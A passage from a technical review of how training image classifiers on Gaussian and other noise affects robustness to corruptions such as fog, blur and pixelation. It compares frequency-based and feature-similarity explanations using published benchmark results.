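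Even this comparison is imperfect because the ordinarily trained networks were different. On pixelation, for example, Ford and colleagues' network was 38.2% accurate and Rusak and colleagues' was 57.4% accurate. The second network therefore had less room to improve, and noise training raised its accuracy by only about 2 points, compared with 9 for the first.

The comparison also does not separate the effects of the three differences in training. Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained ResNet-50 from random weights, but do not say how much worse. Neither group varied the share of clean images while keeping everything else the same. The clean half of each batch is a plausible reason accuracy on clean images did not fall.

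Some of the gain might also come from the extra training. Rusak and colleagues compare their fine-tuned networks with the original networks, which did not receive the additional 30 to 90 training passes. Inception v3 became more accurate even on clean images, so part of its improvement may not come from the noise. Fine-tuning for the same time on clean images alone would show how much of the gain comes from the extra training.

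### Noise in patches

Another way to keep part of the training data clean is to add noise to only part of each image. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) do this in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*. They choose a random point in the image, draw a σ between zero and a maximum, and add Gaussian noise to a square around that point.

The method lies between two older ones. It is ordinary noise training if the square covers the whole picture, and it resembles Cutout if the noise is strong enough to hide everything in the square. Cutout replaces a random square with a uniform colour, which tends to improve accuracy on clean images but not on noisy ones.

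On CIFAR-10, Lopes and colleagues added noise in squares 25 pixels wide, with σ up to 1.0. Part of the square often fell outside the image, so the noise covered about 40% of the image on average. On ImageNet, they drew the width at random up to 250 pixels, and the noise covered about a quarter of the image on average.

The table shows their ImageNet results on the compressed files. The corruption error is the average over the non-noise corruptions, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

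| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption error without noises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.4% | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Noise on the whole image | 75.6% | 75.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Noise in patches | 76.0% | 73.6 |
| ResNet-200 | Ordinary | 78.6% | 68.6 |
| ResNet-200 | Noise on the whole image | 78.7% | 67.8 |
| ResNet-200 | Noise in patches | 78.7% | 63.4 |

Training with noise in patches also avoided the losses on fog and low contrast. When Lopes and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory, noise on the whole image increased ResNet-50's errors by 7% on fog and 5% on low contrast, while noise in patches reduced them by 2% and 4%. Noise on the whole image still worked better on frost and JPEG compression.

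The advantage was larger on CIFAR-10. For a Wide-ResNet, patches of noise cut the non-noise corruption error by 14% compared with ordinary training, while noise on the whole image left it almost unchanged. For a Shake-Shake network, patches cut the error by 22% and noise on the whole image raised it by 11%. Patches also slightly improved clean accuracy on both networks, whereas noise on the whole image lowered it by about 2 points.

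This comparison favours patches because the noise strengths are so different. Lopes and colleagues chose the most robust setting that kept clean accuracy above a minimum, 76.0% for ResNet-50. No setting with noise on the whole image met that minimum, so for whole-image noise they used the setting with the highest clean accuracy, which had σ up to 0.1, compared with 1.0 for patches. Their results show that patches allow much stronger noise at a given clean accuracy, but not that patches are better at the same strength.

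Rusak and colleagues used strong noise on the whole image without that drawback. Their fine-tuned ResNet-50 reached 47.1% accuracy on the non-noise corruptions, compared with 43.7% for the network trained on patches. Both methods include clean image content throughout training, either in other images or outside the patch. Neither group combined patches with fine-tuning, which might improve on both results.

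In tests by Lopes and colleagues, patch noise improved robustness to benchmark corruptions that affect the whole image. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues describe it more narrowly, as a defence against localized corruptions.

Adding noise in patches also worked better than adding it to the whole image in object detection, where a network finds and labels several objects in a picture. On clean images from COCO, a standard detection data set, the usual precision score was 33.2 with ordinary training, 29.3 with noise on the whole image and 34.2 with noise in patches. On images with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.25), both kinds of noise training raised the score from 11.6 to 26.1.

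### AugMix, an alternative without noise

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, tried to achieve robustness without training on anything similar to the benchmark corruptions. Their method applies simple operations, such as rotation, shifting and posterizing (reducing the number of colour levels). It makes three altered versions of each picture, each with one to three operations in a row, and blends them with the original:

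$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, c_i(x)$$

Here cᵢ is the i-th sequence of operations, and the random weights wᵢ add up to 1. The random number m, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains. Blending produces a wide variety of pictures that don't differ too much from the original.

The loss also has a consistency term, which penalizes the network if its class probabilities differ between the original and two blended versions:

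$$L(p, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p;\,p_1;\,p_2)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the three predictions from their mean. It is zero only if all three predictions are identical.

On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix reduced the average error of a Wide-ResNet from 26.9% to 11.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues report improvements on every corruption at every severity, including fog and low contrast. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained networks showed no comparable improvement, although their Wide-ResNet was a different size.

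Rusak and colleagues compared AugMix with noise training on ImageNet-C, using a ResNet-50 for both. AugMix had an accuracy of 50.4% on the non-noise corruptions and 77.5% on clean images, compared with 47.1% and 75.9% for training on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. AugMix was much more accurate on low contrast (51% against 39%), motion blur (54% against 43%) and zoom blur (49% against 42%). Noise training was slightly more accurate on glass blur and JPEG compression.

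AugMix is not completely independent of the test either. Rusak and colleagues point out that posterized images, which AugMix uses in training, look much like heavily compressed JPEGs. This could explain some of its gain on JPEG compression, but not its lead on blur or low contrast.

*Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) still uses AugMix as a baseline and lists its mean corruption error on ResNet-50 as 65.3. Automatically tuning AugMix's settings raised clean accuracy from 77.5% to 78.2% but also raised the corruption error to 68.2. When the three noise corruptions are excluded, AugMix has an error of about 65, compared with about 69 for training on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. With them included, noise training scored 64 in tests by Rusak and colleagues, slightly better than AugMix's 65.3.

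### How an average can mislead

Including or leaving out the noise corruptions can therefore change which method looks best, or even whether noise training seems to help at all. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with ordinary training, in percentage points. Both ResNet-50 rows use the compressed ImageNet-C files.

| Training and test | All corruptions | Without noises | Pixelation | Low contrast |
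|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ up to 0.1, CIFAR-10-C | +4.9 | −1.3 | +15 | −33 |
| Noise, σ up to 0.4, CIFAR-10-C | −1.6 | −8.5 | +7 | −51 |
| Noise, σ up to 0.4, ImageNet-C in memory | +7.6 | +3.0 | +9 | −6 |
| Noise, σ = 0.5, ResNet-50 | +10.2 | +4.8 | +10 | 0 |
| AugMix, ResNet-50 | +9.1 | +8.1 | +12 | +12 |

On ResNet-50, training on Gaussian noise scores about one point better than AugMix when the average includes the noise corruptions, but more than three points worse when it excludes them. Even the average without noises is a poor guide to any particular use. By that average, the first CIFAR-10 network is almost as good as an ordinarily trained one, but it would be much better for pixelated pictures and nearly useless for pictures with very low contrast.

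### Recent studies and vision transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, which compute each feature from a small neighbourhood of pixels. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide the image into square patches and can relate any patch to any other from the first layer. Recent work has not clearly established how plain Gaussian noise training ranks against other training methods for vision transformers.

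*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) found that fine-tuning a vision transformer on noisy images hardly changed its accuracy on blurred ones, and vice versa. Training on noise did improve accuracy on new noisy images. The experimenters fine-tuned the transformer separately on three strengths of noise and three of blur, using 10,000 ImageNet pictures. Although the paper calls its method adversarial, the training images had ordinary Gaussian noise or blur, not perturbations from an attack.

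This conflicts with the results for ResNet-50, where fine-tuning on noise improved results on all four blurs. The transformer might respond differently to noise, but it was also trained on less than 1% as many pictures. Fine-tuning it on the full ImageNet training set with σ = 0.5 would be a fairer test. The cross-effects were at least not harmful in the transformer.

Adding noise to a stronger method can also help a little. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) tests combinations of AugMix and noise on ImageNet-C, using a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. In one set of results, adding Gaussian noise to AugMix lowered the average error on the twelve non-noise corruptions from 81.6% to 80.7%, and adding impulse noise lowered it to 80.4%. The errors on fog and low contrast also fell slightly. Surprisingly, Gaussian noise helped even less on the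 three noise corruptions, lowering errors by only about half a point. The networks had much higher errors than the ones Rusak and colleagues tested, so the gain may not carry over to better classifiers.

*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) uses several baselines, including noise added to image patches, AugMix and methods that blend images. One of the models tested is a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. To keep the comparison fair, the noise baseline uses only types of noise absent from the test sets. The tests also include a newer set of corruptions that differ more from the original fifteen, which makes it harder for a method to score well by using augmentations that resemble the benchmark.

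The starting network may matter more than the choice of noise. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning networks trained on very large data sets gives substantially better robustness than training from random weights. Rusak and colleagues also got better results from fine-tuning, but their starting network was trained only on ImageNet. Added noise could help less with a network trained on far more varied pictures, because those pictures may already include many blurred, compressed and noisy photographs.

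## Why some disturbances benefit and others do not

Training on Gaussian noise makes networks better at classifying pictures that are pixelated or seen through frosted glass, but often worse at classifying foggy or low-contrast ones. Researchers have proposed two main explanations. One is that noise training makes a network rely on the coarse features of a picture instead of its fine detail. The other is that training on one kind of damage helps with any damage that has a similar effect inside the network.

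### Coarse and fine detail

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across a picture. In a photograph of a dark cat on a pale sofa, the outline of the cat's body is low-frequency, while its whiskers and the weave of the fabric are high-frequency. The Fourier transform makes this precise by expressing the picture as a sum of waves, each with its own direction, strength and number of cycles. In an image 32 pixels wide, the slowest wave goes from dark to light and back once. The fastest alternates between dark and light at every pixel, completing 16 cycles.

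Most of the energy (the squared strength of the component waves) in natural images is at low frequencies, and it falls roughly as the inverse square of the frequency. Gaussian noise has the same average energy at every frequency, because its value at one pixel is unrelated to its value at the next. It therefore first obscures fine detail, which is at high frequencies.

The table shows the energy of a 32 × 32 picture divided by the energy of the noise at the same frequency. It assumes that the picture's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 and that its energy is exactly inversely proportional to the square of the frequency.

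| Cycles across the picture | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 19 |
| 4 | 19 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 0.08 |

At σ = 0.4, patterns with more than about four cycles are weaker than the noise. The network can still detect coarser patterns during training, so relying on them helps it classify images.

### Fourier heat maps and filtered noise

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested this idea by measuring how much each wave disrupts a network. For each frequency (i, j), they take a pattern U that contains a single wave and has an ℓ2 length of 1. They add it to a test image X:

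$$\tilde X_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here v sets the size of the disturbance and r is randomly 1 or −1. They disturb the red, green and blue values separately, then measure the network's error rate over many images. The error rate sets the colour of one point on a square chart called the Fourier heat map, with the lowest frequencies at its centre. A 32 × 32 image has 514 distinct waves, so the chart shows the results of 514 tests.

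The CIFAR-10 test used 1,000 images and waves of length v = 4. A wave of that length changes the values in one colour channel by 0.125 in root mean square. The ordinarily trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with σ up to 0.1 made the network much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the very lowest. ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet showed the same pattern, with σ up to 0.4 for the noise-trained one.

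Yin and colleagues also tested filtered noise, which is closer to real image corruption than a single wave. They drew Gaussian noise, removed all frequencies outside a chosen band and rescaled the rest to an ℓ2 norm of 8. When only the nine lowest-frequency components remained, the normally trained network had less than half the error rate of the noise-trained one. With high-frequency noise, the noise-trained network did far better. Since the noise always had the same norm, its frequency must have caused the reversal.

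A later method gives a similar chart without adding waves. A small wave changes the loss by the wave's size times the component of the loss gradient along it, so the Fourier transform of the gradient gives the sensitivity to every wave at once. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, used this measure and found that the most disruptive frequencies depend on the data set, the training method and the network design, so heat maps from one network may not describe another.

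### From frequency to fog and low contrast

Lowering the contrast of a picture to a fraction c moves every pixel value towards the average brightness m. The change is

$$C(X) - X = -(1-c)\,(X - m)$$

The change made by lowering contrast is a scaled copy of the picture itself, apart from its average, so its energy is mostly at low frequencies. Fog adds a smooth haze, which is also mostly low-frequency. Yin and colleagues' explanation is that noise training makes the network depend more on low-frequency information, which fog and low contrast then damage.

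They checked this on CIFAR-10 by putting a fixed filter in front of a network and training the network without noise. The low-pass filter removed high frequencies and kept about 22% of the frequency components. The high-pass filter removed only the average brightness and the waves that run exactly along the rows or columns. The table shows accuracy averaged over five severities.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Noise training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
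|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% | 53.7% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 60.0% | 36.2% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 91.6% | 62.3% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.7% | 90.6% | 74.9% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 86.1% | 72.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% | 88.1% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% | 78.1% |

Removing fine detail from images lowered accuracy on fog and low contrast even without noise in training, which is good evidence for the frequency explanation. On ImageNet, the high-pass filter, which keeps fine detail, raised accuracy on fog from 57% to 65% and on low contrast from 44% to 49%.

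But noise training does more than filter out high frequencies. The low-pass filter lowered accuracy on fog and low contrast about half as much as noise training did. It raised accuracy on shot noise by 7 points, compared with 25 for noise training, even though it cuts the length of the noise vector by more than half. The filter also improved accuracy on both blurs, unlike noise training.

The blur results fit the frequency explanation poorly. Blurring mainly removes high frequencies, so a network that has learned to ignore them should lose little accuracy on blurred images. Yin and colleagues found that noise training raised accuracy on Gaussian blur by 6 points, but Ford and colleagues had found a loss of 1 point with the same network design and noise range. Gains and losses of a few points on blur may depend largely on the training run.

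The explanation for low contrast is also incomplete. Lowering contrast weakens coarse and fine patterns by the same factor, so it is not obvious why relying on coarse patterns should be a disadvantage. Noise training may make the network ignore any pattern weaker than the training noise. Lowering contrast to 15% reduces the energy of every wave to about 2% of its original value. In the earlier example with σ = 0.1, a pattern with four cycles would then drop from 19 times the energy of the noise to less than half of it. The network might ignore this pattern even when the low-contrast picture contains no noise. This would also explain why accuracy falls so steeply at the highest severity, but Yin and colleagues did not test it.

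Whether training on noise helps with a disturbance depends on more than frequency. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random low-frequency noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on fog itself fell at every severity, from 96% to 91% at the mildest and from 74% to 46% at the strongest.

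Their explanation is that a network can do without high frequencies, where natural images have little energy, but not without low ones. Another, simpler reason why fog noise is a poor substitute for fog is that fog lowers the contrast of the scene behind it, whereas added noise does not. So two disturbances with the same average spectrum can still require the network to learn different things.

### Frequency and adversarial attacks

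Changing which frequencies a network relies on does not make it hard to attack. Yin and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained network with PGD and found that the perturbations had energy at all frequencies. Against an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency. Removing high frequencies therefore still leaves the attacker many low-frequency perturbations. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, is a weak defence for the same reason.

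*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) describes a more direct test. The experimenters trained networks on images filtered with a band-pass filter modelled on human vision, an extreme low-pass filter that kept fewer than 3.5 cycles per image, or one of two kinds of Gaussian blur. They varied the share of filtered training images to produce weaker and stronger biases. None of these networks withstood attacks better than the one trained without filtering. The small adversarial gain from noise training therefore probably comes from something else, such as the larger logit gap, and not from a preference for coarse patterns.

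### Similarity inside the network

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, proposed that training on altered images helps with corruptions that the network represents in a similar way. In one experiment, they trained CIFAR-10 networks on pictures made by overlaying several altered copies. Shifting or rotating the copies improved accuracy on motion blur, while changing their colours did not. None of the training images contained motion blur, but overlaid copies that are slightly misaligned look like a blurred picture.

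To measure similarity, they take an ordinarily trained network and record h, the output of its last hidden layer. They represent an alteration t by the average change it causes in that output:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,h(t(x)) - h(x)\,\right]$$

The minimal sample distance between a training method and a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a\in A}\,\left\|\, f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c\left[f(c)\right]\,\right\|_2$$

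where A is a large sample of the alterations that the method produces and c is a random instance of the corruption. On CIFAR-10 they averaged over 100 images and 100 instances of each corruption, and searched 100,000 alterations for the closest one.

They use the closest alteration rather than the average because a few relevant training examples can be enough. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share had fallen almost to zero. The average alteration moved steadily away from impulse noise as the share fell, so it predicted the error poorly. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues likewise found that noise on a tenth of the training images gives most of the benefit.

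Mintun and colleagues then trained networks on 512 combinations of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. It was 0.90 for impulse noise, 0.68 for fog and 0.66 for low contrast, but only 0.35 for pixelation and 0.33 for JPEG compression. Noise training greatly improves accuracy on pixelation and JPEG compression, so the measure is weakest on two of the results that most need explaining. None of the nine operations adds random noise, so these correlations provide little direct evidence about noise training.

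The patch noise from Lopes and colleagues is a more relevant test. The network's features for it are similar to those for the noise corruptions and for glass blur, which acts more like noise than like the other blurs, probably because it swaps pixels. The similarity measure therefore explains a gain on glass blur that its name would not suggest.

### A benchmark of dissimilar corruptions

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that are very different from the usual ones. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and selected the ten whose effects on a network's features differed most from those of the standard benchmark. They chose severities that gave an ordinarily trained network about the same average error as the standard benchmark does. They did this separately for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and fixed the selection method before looking at the results of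 any augmentation.

The table shows error rates, so lower is better. The adversarial noise training row uses the version from Rusak and colleagues whose generator can produce noise that is correlated across neighbouring pixels.

| Training | ImageNet, standard corruptions | ImageNet, new corruptions | CIFAR-10, standard corruptions | CIFAR-10, new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | 27.0% | 27.1% |
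| Noise in patches | 49.3% | 56.6% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| Adversarial noise training | 48.8% | 53.9% | – | – |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 11.1% | 16.0% |

On ImageNet, training with noise in patches cut the error by almost 9 points on the standard corruptions but by only 1 point on the new ones. AugMix, which alters images in more varied ways, kept more of its gain. Mintun and colleagues also tested several networks whose robustness did not come mainly from altered training images. These networks did not have consistently higher errors on the new corruptions than on the standard ones, so the new corruptions are not simply harder.

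The results fit the similarity explanation, but many also fit the frequency explanation. Mintun and colleagues note that the new benchmark has fewer high-frequency corruptions. On CIFAR-10, training with noise in patches raised the error on brown noise, which has most of its energy at low frequencies, from 27% to 30%. One would expect a loss there, given Yin and colleagues' heat maps.

Results on one of the new corruptions fit the frequency explanation better than the distance measure. "Blue noise sample" scatters dark pixels over the picture and is far from the standard corruptions in the network's features, yet training on noise in patches cut the error on it from 43% to 9% on CIFAR-10. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may have failed here, since the corruption is conceptually similar to impulse noise but with dark pixels instead of bright ones.

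Both explanations suggest training on varied images. AutoAugment does this by applying a learned mixture of image operations. When Yin and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10 without its brightness and contrast operations, accuracy was 95% on both fog and low contrast. Average accuracy over all 15 corruptions was 86%, compared with 83% for noise training. AutoAugment lowered accuracy only on pixelation.

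Training on a variety of corruptions improves accuracy on some new corruptions more than others. Yin and colleagues trained networks on nearly all of the corruptions, leaving out the one used in the test. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from 54% to 90%, but accuracy on fog rose by less than one percentage point, even though the training included low contrast and changes in brightness.

### Changing the shape of the noise

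Another way to compare the explanations is to keep the noise independent from pixel to pixel, so that its spectrum stays flat, and change how large the individual pixel changes are. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, did this by drawing noise uniformly from ℓp balls. An ℓp ball is the set of all changes δ that satisfy

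$$\left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon$$

When an image has thousands of pixel values, the change δ to a single value has a probability density close to exp(−(|δ|/s)ᵖ), where s sets the scale and p sets the shape. For p = 2, this is Gaussian noise. Smaller p gives many tiny changes and a few large ones, while very large p gives nearly uniform noise. For p = 0, Siedel and colleagues set a fraction of the values to 0 or 1, which is much like salt-and-pepper noise.

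They trained three network designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet. The table gives error rates for one of these designs, DenseNet, on CIFAR-100. The corruption averages cover 19 corruptions, four of which are types of noise. The standard deviations are calculated from the published values of p and ε and do not account for clipping.

| Training noise | Standard deviation | Clean images | All corruptions | Without noises |
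|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.2% | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| p = 0.5 | 0.044 | 26.4% | 43.1% | 44.2% |
| p = 1 | 0.046 | 29.1% | 45.6% | 46.3% |
| p = 2 (Gaussian) | 0.045 | 29.0% | 46.3% | 46.4% |
| p = 50 (nearly uniform) | 0.042 | 29.0% | 47.0% | 46.7% |

The four noises have almost the same strength and the same flat spectrum, so if only frequency mattered, they should work about equally well. The results for p = 1, 2 and 50 are nearly equal, and the differences are small enough to be chance. Noise with p = 0.5 did better in every column, including the one for clean images. Its occasional large changes may resemble a wider range of corruptions, as the similarity explanation would suggest.

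Training on noise with any p above zero improved robustness to all the other noises with p above zero, but it did not prepare the networks well for noise with p = 0. Training on noise with p = 0 gave very good results on that noise but weaker results on the rest.

Siedel and colleagues explain this by overlap. Samples of ℓ1 and ℓ2 noise mostly fall in the same region of image space, so training on one also helps with the other. Samples of ℓ0 and ℓ2 noise almost never fall in each other's regions. Overlap is a reasonable first guess, but it describes only where the noisy images lie, not how the network responds to them. It also doesn't explain why Gaussian training worked so well on impulse noise for Ford and colleagues and for Rusak and colleagues. Their networks were trained on much stronger noise, which contains more large changes.

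Combining different noises helped more than any single one. One mixture drew at random from ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise, at ten strengths each. Averaged over the CIFAR experiments, it cut the error on non-noise corruptions by 4.8 points, compared with 1.2 for a single ℓ2 noise. On Tiny ImageNet, it cut this error by 0.7 points, while a single ℓ2 noise raised it by 0.8. But the mixture varied the strength of the noise as well as its shape, and training at a single strength is a known weakness. Training a network on ℓ2 noise at all ten strengths would show how much the different shapes contribute.

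### What happens in the first layers

Noise training could work by making the network's first filters smoother. If a filter averages k × k pixels, independent pixel noise of variance σ² has a variance of only σ²/k² in the output, while coarse patterns pass through almost unchanged. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) tested ResNet-50 networks with different first-layer filter sizes and image resolutions, trained on five sets of photographs, including pets, aircraft and cars. Larger filters and lower resolutions improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, and the errors tended to fall quadratically. The paper also proves that noise energy falls quadratically with filter size if larger filters pass only correspondingly lower frequencies.

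This makes early averaging a plausible mechanism, but the experiments varied the design of the network rather than the noise in its training. To find out whether noise training produces smoother filters, one would compare the first layers of two otherwise identical networks. Yin and colleagues devised a suitable measure, the distance by which each wave moves the output of a given layer:

$$\left\|\,z_h(X) - z_h(\tilde X_{i,j})\,\right\|$$

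Here z_h is the output of layer h. If the noise-trained network responded less to high frequencies in its first layer, the filtering would start there. If the difference appeared only in later layers, the network would have to detect and remove the noise after combining information from many pixels.

Some of the benefit may not require new filters. Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers using stored averages and standard deviations. Mintun and colleagues updated only these values to match the altered images, leaving the filters unchanged. The distance between the alterations and a corruption still predicted the error on that corruption, though less well than after full training. The alterations were geometric and colour operations, so it is not yet known how much of the gain from noise training such an update could provide.

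### Salt-and-pepper and uniform noise

Geirhos and colleagues found near-chance accuracy when they trained on salt-and-pepper noise and tested on uniform noise, or the reverse. This is the hardest result to explain. An earlier report, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), describes a similar outcome in preliminary experiments, where fine-tuning on uniform noise did not improve accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise. Because fine-tuning starts from already trained weights, training from random weights cannot be the whole reason for the failure.

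Both noises change each pixel independently, so both have energy at all frequencies. If training on either one taught a network to ignore high frequencies, the network should also cope better with the other, but the experiment contradicts this prediction. At most, the frequency explanation could account for results in milder noise, where enough of the image remains for a general preference for coarse patterns to help.

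The overlap explanation correctly predicts the failure, since salt-and-pepper noise leaves some pixels unchanged and uniform noise changes nearly all of them. But it also predicts failure when the noise is mild, and Gaussian training has worked on mild impulse noise.

The similarity explanation could fit both results if the two noises affect the network's features similarly when weak but differently when strong. Mintun and colleagues did not measure this. Geirhos and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained ResNet-152 classified almost every picture with strong uniform noise as a bottle, which gives some reason to expect strong noise to have a distinctive effect. If strong salt-and-pepper noise led the network to favour a different class, the two noises would probably be far apart in its features. If the network classified those pictures as bottles too, the noises might be close together,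 and the similarity explanation would wrongly predict that training on one helps with the other.

Measuring the distance between the two noises at each strength used by Geirhos and colleagues would test the similarity explanation without training any new networks. Testing the frequency explanation would require noise with the same spectrum as salt-and-pepper noise but a different distribution of pixel changes. Such noise can be made by splitting the changes that salt-and-pepper noise causes in a picture into waves and shifting each wave by a random amount. This keeps the energy at every frequency but turns a few large changes into many moderate ones. If a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise failed on the shifted version at the same strength, the cause would have to be the distribution or arrangement of the pixel changes.
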